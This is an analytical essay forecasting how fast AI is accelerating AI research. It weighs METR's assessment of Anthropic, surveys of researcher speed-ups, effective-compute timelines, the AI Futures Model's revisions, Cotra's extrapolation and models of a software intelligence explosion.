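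The timing also fits nostalgebraist's explanation poorly. OpenAI's break came with its first reasoning models, but Anthropic's came about eight months after February 2025, when Claude 3.7 Sonnet could already reason at length before answering. The explanation could still be right if Anthropic's early reasoning models used little reinforcement learning and the company scaled it up only later in the year, but outsiders don't have the compute figures to check.

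One weakness in METR's account is that its main analysis uses a single new rate for the whole period, even though METR says other factors played a large role in late 2025 and AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. For the rate to stay constant, the other factors would have had to fade about as fast as AI's contribution grew. dprkay suggests that progress may instead have run at about 1.5 times the old rate for much of 2026 and reached 2 times only recently. dprkay also refitted the chart with a jump when Anthropic's larger Mythos models appeared, and got a later rate 1.6 to 1.7 times the earlier one. METR argues against a jump alone, but a jump followed by a smaller speed-up fits the public data points well.

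Ordinary growth in research input could explain more of the change. Two of the 11 Anthropic researchers quoted in METR's assessment mentioned hiring, and one called it the biggest factor. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, which is different from experiment compute. Tadepalli attributes much of Anthropic's acceleration to R&D compute, though outsiders can't tell how fast the company's R&D compute grew.

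AI assistance has probably contributed to Anthropic's speed-up. Most of METR's team reached that view, and they saw internal evidence that outsiders didn't. The public evidence doesn't show that AI's share is as high as 80%. Some of what METR credits to AI could instead come from more reinforcement learning, more staff and more experiments.

### How much AI speeds up individual researchers

Researchers report effects far larger than a factor of 2. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's staff estimated on average in informal Slack polls in October 2026 that the company's best internal model sped up their work about twelvefold. METR treated this as very loose evidence. In May, METR (2026) had reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and found that the company's staff survey gave little evidence about risk because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. Earlier METR research had also shown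 that answers to such surveys can be badly calibrated.

Even if the twelvefold gain is accurate, a whole project would speed up by less than that. If half of a project's time goes to writing code and analysing results, and the other half to waiting for training runs, a twelvefold gain on the first half cuts the total time by 46%, which makes the project about 1.8 times as fast. An unlimited gain could at most double the project's speed unless the waiting time also shrank. AI can shorten the waiting time indirectly by helping researchers design smaller experiments, and it can change which ideas they try. One Anthropic researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more of them.

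Controlled experiments would be better evidence than polls, but they have become hard to run. METR found that AI tools made experienced open-source developers 20% slower in early 2025. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) explains why a larger follow-up gave unreliable results. Many developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, so the study probably lost some of the people whom AI helps most. Those who did take part often ran several agents at once, which made it hard to time each task. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have changed who signed up.

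OpenAI's September 2026 study of its own researchers uses internal records instead of polls, such as how much they used coding agents and how many experiments they ran. Both rose in 2026. This shows that the researchers changed how they worked, but it doesn't show how much faster OpenAI's models improved as a result.

The study also suggests that cost could limit the use of AI agents. dprkay reads one of its charts as showing that the heaviest tenth of users doubled their spending on tokens between 10 July and 15 August, to at least $7,500 a day each at customer prices. If OpenAI's own cost is a tenth of that, it spends about $190,000 per person over 250 working days. Three more doublings would raise that to $1.5 million. dprkay thinks OpenAI can afford only a few more, although researchers could use tokens less wastefully. The agents also run on chips that could otherwise run experiments,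 so a laboratory that relies more on AI labour has to decide how much experiment compute to give up.

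## What the two rates imply for when AI research is automated

To turn growth rates into a date, a forecaster has to know how much more effective compute AI needs before it can do some job, such as the whole of AI research. The waiting time is then

years = log(required increase) / log(yearly growth factor of effective compute)

Suppose full automation of AI research needs 20,000 times the effective compute of today's best models. If training compute grows 4-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency 3-fold, effective compute grows 12-fold a year and reaches that level in four years. If compute growth slows to 2-fold a year, reaching that level takes about five and a half years. If efficiency growth slows to 2-fold as well, it takes about seven.

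The 20,000 figure is made up. Researchers have measured the two rates, but nobody has measured how much effective compute full automation needs, so that amount is the largest unknown in the calculation. If the estimate is off by a factor of 100, the date moves by almost two years at the fastest of these rates and by more than three at the slowest.

| Required increase | Years at 12 times a year | Years at 6 times a year | Years at 4 times a year |
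|---|---|---|---|
| 200 times | 2.1 | 3.0 | 3.8 |
| 20,000 times | 4.0 | 5.5 | 7.1 |
| 2 million times | 5.8 | 8.1 | 10.5 |

A slowdown that starts later delays near milestones less. If both rates hold until the end of 2028 and then each fall to 2-fold a year, effective compute will already have grown 144-fold before the slowdown. The slowdown then delays a milestone that needs 200-fold growth by about a month, one that needs 20,000-fold growth by a year and a half, and one that needs 2-million-fold growth by three years.

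### Time horizons under a compute slowdown

Whitfill and colleagues made a forecast of this kind for METR's time horizon, the length of software task that a model completes half the time. They assume that time horizon depends on effective compute, and that algorithmic efficiency follows Jones's model of research with experiment compute as the only input. Efficiency then grows r times as fast as experiment compute on a logarithmic scale. If training and experiment compute both grow at rate g,

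growth rate of time horizon = γ × (1 + r) × g

Here γ is the percentage by which time horizon rises when training compute rises 1% and methods stay the same. The 1 in the brackets is the direct effect of larger training runs, and r is the effect of the better methods researchers find by running more experiments. If γ and r are constant, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of time horizon.

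At OpenAI, R&D compute and time horizon grew at nearly the same rate between 2018 and 2025. If the company's compute only doubled each year, time horizon would therefore also roughly double under the model, instead of growing 3.3-fold. Whitfill and colleagues checked whether γ is constant by comparing models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. One shared slope explained 91% of the variation within families, but time horizon levelled off a little for the largest models. If that continued, extra compute would help less than the forecast assumes.

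They then used OpenAI's own projection of its compute spending, in which growth stays near its past pace until about 2028 and slows afterwards. Under this projection, AI reaches a one-month time horizon at 50% reliability in 2033, instead of in 2029 as the simple trend suggests. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years, because models reach that horizon later and more of the remaining progress falls in the slow years.

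Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that their forecast leaves out any contribution from AI to research. Experiment compute is the only input, so extra labour of any kind adds nothing, and research cannot progress faster than compute allows. Their dates are therefore a reasonable guide if experiments are the bottleneck, but probably too late otherwise.

### The AI Futures Model

In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described a scenario in which AI fully automates coding and then advances to superintelligence, all during 2027. That was their single most likely year for artificial general intelligence, though their median estimates were somewhat later. In December 2025 the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, replaced its forecasting method with the *AI Futures Model* (2025). The new model put full automation of coding three to five years later than the earlier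 one had, in significant part because it assumed smaller speed-ups from AI before that point.

In the newer model, software research speeds up as AI takes over more coding and research. This research adds ECI points on top of the fixed number that each tenfold increase in training compute adds. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project put the frontier at 161 points and its growth at 15 points a year.

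The model still needs a required level of effective compute. Its first target is an "Automated Coder", an AI so useful that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than give up AI for coding. The group estimates the level from METR's time horizon, from AI companies' revenue, or from coding uplift, which is how many times faster engineers work with AI. It prefers uplift, and gives a simple version of the method:

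- Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*, put uplift at 2 in August 2026, so the gain over working without AI was 1.
- He assumed that this gain doubles every five months.
- An Automated Coder would need an uplift of 20, or a gain of 19.

Going from 1 to 19 takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which gives May 2028. If uplift was only 1.2 in August, which would be consistent with METR's developer experiments, the same calculation gives May 2029. A doubling time of three and a half months, which the group derived from Anthropic's staff surveys, gives November 2027.

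All three ways of setting the level gave similar dates, which the group found mildly encouraging. But the same few people chose the inputs, and they acknowledge that their existing views may have influenced their choices. Eli Lifland, another of the forecasters, adds time to his forecast to allow for flaws nobody has noticed. The *AI 2027* model had given him December 2028 for a similar milestone, but he had moved his own median to 2030, which he now thinks looks more accurate.

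The forecasts have moved both later and earlier. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his by a similar amount. The August revision made both medians slightly earlier.

In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that quantitative measures were advancing at about 65% of the pace predicted in the group's scenario. At that pace, the transition from automated coding to superintelligence would begin in late 2027 and end in mid-2029, and they expected slower growth in training compute and staff to delay it further. By August, the estimate had risen to between 70% and 90% of the predicted pace.

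### The November 2026 revision

METR's assessment of Anthropic then changed the forecasts sharply. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) started from METR's finding that the pace of progress had roughly doubled, mostly because of AI, and calculated that AI alone had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive, had put the chance of an effect that large by November at less than 4%.

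All the forecasters now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, assuming nobody deliberately slows development. The term refers roughly to the point at which a company would do better with only AI researchers than with the best human team and no AI. Kokotajlo, the most bullish forecaster, previously gave a 50% chance of reaching that point before 2029. The forecasters also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

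| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, keeping only simulations that match the 1.7-fold effect | February 2027 (median) |
| Straight-line growth in research taste (skill at choosing experiments) | July or September 2027 |
| Growth in uplift per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Trend in the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI automates | Late 2027 |
| Exponential growth in the labour uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |

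These methods agree partly because they draw on the same evidence, much of it from one company. The earliest date is the least trustworthy. A 1.7-fold effect was very unlikely under the model, so only its extreme simulations pass the filter, and these are informative only if the model was right about everything except speed. When Lifland and colleagues also required the effect to have been 1.2-fold in May, the simulations gave later dates. They looked for what had gone wrong in the model but reached no firm conclusion.

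The starting figure is uncertain too. METR estimated a 1.4-fold speed-up for all developers, not just Anthropic. If AI caused 80% of that on a logarithmic scale, its effect is about 1.3-fold. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speed-up of 1.15- to 1.3-fold during 2026, so an effect of 1.3-fold would be within the range he expected.

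Other forecasters changed their estimates less. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 is a little less likely than not, but unless someone slows development, he would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) reports that Ege Erdil gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion produces AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo gives more than 50%. Erdil's median estimate for full automation is 2040.

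Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, objects to the last step. People who expect superintelligence much later often accept that AI research may soon be automated, but think other fields will slow progress because data there is hard to collect. METR measured how much AI speeds up AI research, so its assessment provides no evidence about those other fields. The objection weakens the 35% to 65% estimate but doesn't affect the date for automated AI research.

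### Cotra's extrapolation

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) works backwards from a doubling in the pace of AI progress to estimate how much faster researchers must be working. Growth in training compute did not speed up, so algorithmic efficiency has to supply the whole increase. On Cotra's assumptions, efficiency must improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast as before. She widens the range to 2 to 3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment of Anthropic.

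Researchers also need compute for experiments. If labour and experiment compute matter equally and σ, the elasticity of substitution, is 1, then with compute fixed, research input is proportional to the square root of labour. Tripling research input therefore takes nine times the labour, and the range of 2 to 3 becomes 4 to 9. Faster progress also uses up the easier ideas sooner, so Cotra guesses that the labour gain is now about 10-fold, close to the 12-fold gain that Anthropic's staff reported. She compares it to researchers living through ten days for each day that passes outside, which is not the same as hiring ten times as many people.

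Each step magnifies errors in the previous one. The table repeats the calculation with training compute growing 4-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency initially growing 3-fold a year, before any adjustment for new ideas becoming harder to find.

| Speed-up in overall progress | Speed-up in efficiency growth | Labour gain needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.7 | 2.8 |
| 1.4 | 1.9 | 3.6 |
| 2 | 3.3 | 11 |
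| 3 | 5.5 | 30 |

METR would not be surprised by a true speed-up of 1.3 or 3, so the labour gain could range from about 3-fold to 30-fold. The staff's own estimate matches, but this is weak support because METR gave little weight to the polls behind it.

Cotra's naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds, with better AI speeding up the research that produces the next AI. A toy calculation shows how that can happen. Progress now runs at twice the old pace, so a year's worth of progress at the old pace takes six months. If the pace doubles after each such year's worth, the next takes three months, the one after that six weeks, and the total never exceeds twelve months. If the pace rises only 20% each time, the total approaches three years. If the pace stays at twice the old one, ten years' worth of progress takes five years.

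Cotra calls the extrapolation naive and makes it conditional on compounding. She describes the 10-fold labour gain as very uncertain and says it could plausibly be much larger or smaller. She had not seen the evidence that Anthropic redacted. Her argument best supports taking a short timeline seriously. Whether the pace doubles or stalls depends on how quickly research gets harder as AI labour grows.

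### Automated research on a fixed stock of chips

AI could in principle speed up its own development without new chips. Eth and Davidson call the resulting acceleration a software intelligence explosion. They hold hardware constant to isolate this effect, but they expect hardware to keep growing in reality, which makes an explosion somewhat more likely than their analysis suggests.

In the simplest model, the automated researchers are programs running on the fixed chips. If algorithmic efficiency A doubles, the same chips do twice as much research. (This assumes that gains in training efficiency also make models cheaper to run.) Research input is then proportional to A, and Jones's equation becomes

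growth rate of A = θ × A^λ / A^β = θ × A^(λ − β)

If λ is larger than β, r is above 1 and every gain in efficiency makes the next one come sooner. If r is below 1, research gets harder faster than the AI workforce grows, and progress slows. If r is exactly 1, efficiency grows at a steady exponential rate. If λ is 1 and the first doubling takes four months, the times are as follows.

| r | Each doubling takes | Ten doublings take |
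|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Twice as long as the last | 341 years |
| 0.8 | 19% longer | 8 years |
| 1 | The same time | 3.3 years |
| 1.2 | 11% less time | 25 months |
| 1.6 | 23% less time | 16 months |
| 2 | 29% less time | 13 months |

Published estimates of r lie on both sides of 1, so they are consistent with anything from a brief burst of progress to ten doublings, a gain of about 1,000-fold, in little more than a year. In Davidson's illustration, progress accelerates sharply within five to eight months of automation if r is above 1.

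Eth and Davidson argue that an explosion could plausibly follow. Soon after AI can do all AI research, a company could run orders of magnitude more automated researchers than there are leading human ones, so progress would immediately jump. In their model, progress would then keep accelerating because software efficiency seems to have grown faster than the research effort behind it, which would put r above 1. The first systems able to fully automate AI research could then produce far more advanced ones within months.

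Eth and Davidson take two obstacles seriously. The first is that a fixed stock of chips limits the number of experiments. If labour and experiment compute matter equally, with σ at 1, research input rises only with the square root of A. Progress then accelerates only if r exceeds 2, so the 1.6 in the earlier example would not be enough. Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms also reduce the compute each experiment needs. If that compute falls in inverse proportion to A, the threshold returns to 1. It does fall that way for tests on models of a fixed capability, but a full-scale test takes as many FLOP as before. The threshold therefore depends on how much researchers can learn from small runs, and probably lies between 1 and 2 if σ is close to 1. If σ is well below 1, the limit on experiments could cap the speed-up whatever the value of r.

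The second obstacle is training time. A company that trains each generation for three months gets four generations a year, however many researchers it has. It can use a threefold efficiency gain to train an equally capable model in one month, but it can't use the same gain to train a more capable one. The AI Futures Project added training time to its forecasting model in August, which lowered its estimated probability of very fast takeoffs.

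### Scale-dependent gains and Davidson's correction

Another objection is that estimates of r include efficiency gains that came from larger training runs, which would disappear once the number of chips was fixed. Excluding those gains lowers r from 1.7 to 0.9 on Forethought's figures, which is enough to change the predicted outcome from an intelligence explosion to a slowdown.

Davidson accepted the objection in November 2026 but argued that the effect is small if a company compares its methods often. In his invented example, a company trained its best model with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 and with 3 × 10²⁵ in 2026. The 2025 methods would have needed 10²⁶ FLOP to match the 2026 model, so efficiency appears to have grown 3.3-fold. If the company already used mixture of experts in 2025, the growing benefit of that design improves both years' methods and mostly cancels out. The comparison overstates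 only the gains from methods new in 2026, because of one year's growth in compute.

Davidson proposes a measurement that removes this advantage too:

1. Train a model with the 2026 methods but only the 2025 amount of compute, 10²⁵ FLOP.
2. Use the scaling curve for the 2025 methods to find how much compute they would need to match it, say 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP.
3. Divide the second figure by the first, which gives an efficiency gain of 2.5-fold.

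On a logarithmic scale, 2.5-fold is 24% less than 3.3-fold, so r falls by 24%. An estimate of 1.6 becomes 1.2, still above the simplest threshold, but an estimate of 1.2 becomes 0.9, which is below it.

The reply works for companies' internal figures, such as the rumoured gains of 10 times a year, if companies calculate them the way Davidson guesses. It doesn't work for estimates from public data that compare today's models with designs from many years ago. The measurement also keeps only the final training run at last year's size. Researchers may have needed this year's larger experiments to find the new methods, and they couldn't run those experiments in an explosion. The measurement would still be far better evidence than anything now public, and Davidson asks AI companies to publish it.

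### How likely an explosion is

Epoch AI's Anson Ho estimates that efficiency grows tenfold a year, which implies a higher r, but he gives more weight to the objection that efficiency gains depend on scale. If training runs stopped growing, automated researchers would have to find either methods that improve very steeply with scale or many smaller ones that help at any scale. Ho suspects that both are hard to find, because people would otherwise have found them already.

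Magic's tenfold gain at fixed compute suggests that people had missed some improvements. Ho also allows that AI might drive an explosion just by building better environments for reinforcement learning, because better data may depend less on scale. He ended up thinking an explosion was less likely than he had before, but he didn't rule it out. He gives about a 15% chance to a 100,000-fold efficiency gain in a single year, which would take five years at his estimate of the current pace.

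METR's findings moved Davidson somewhat the other way. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) separates the feedback loop into three links. The first link, from more capable AI to more research labour, now looks much stronger to him, because about two years' worth of ordinary ECI progress produced far more labour than he expected. The last link, from research effort to better AI, looks a little stronger to him.

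Davidson changed his mind least about the middle link, from labour to total research effort. With σ at 0.5, extra labour could at most double research effort, which is too little for the 2.5- to 3-fold rise that Cotra infers. METR's result is therefore evidence against such a strict bottleneck, unless Anthropic's experiment compute also grew faster. It doesn't test the milder view that Davidson finds more plausible, in which compute caps progress at several times today's pace. He thinks an explosion may or may not happen, but he expects automated research to make progress much faster even if it never accelerates further.
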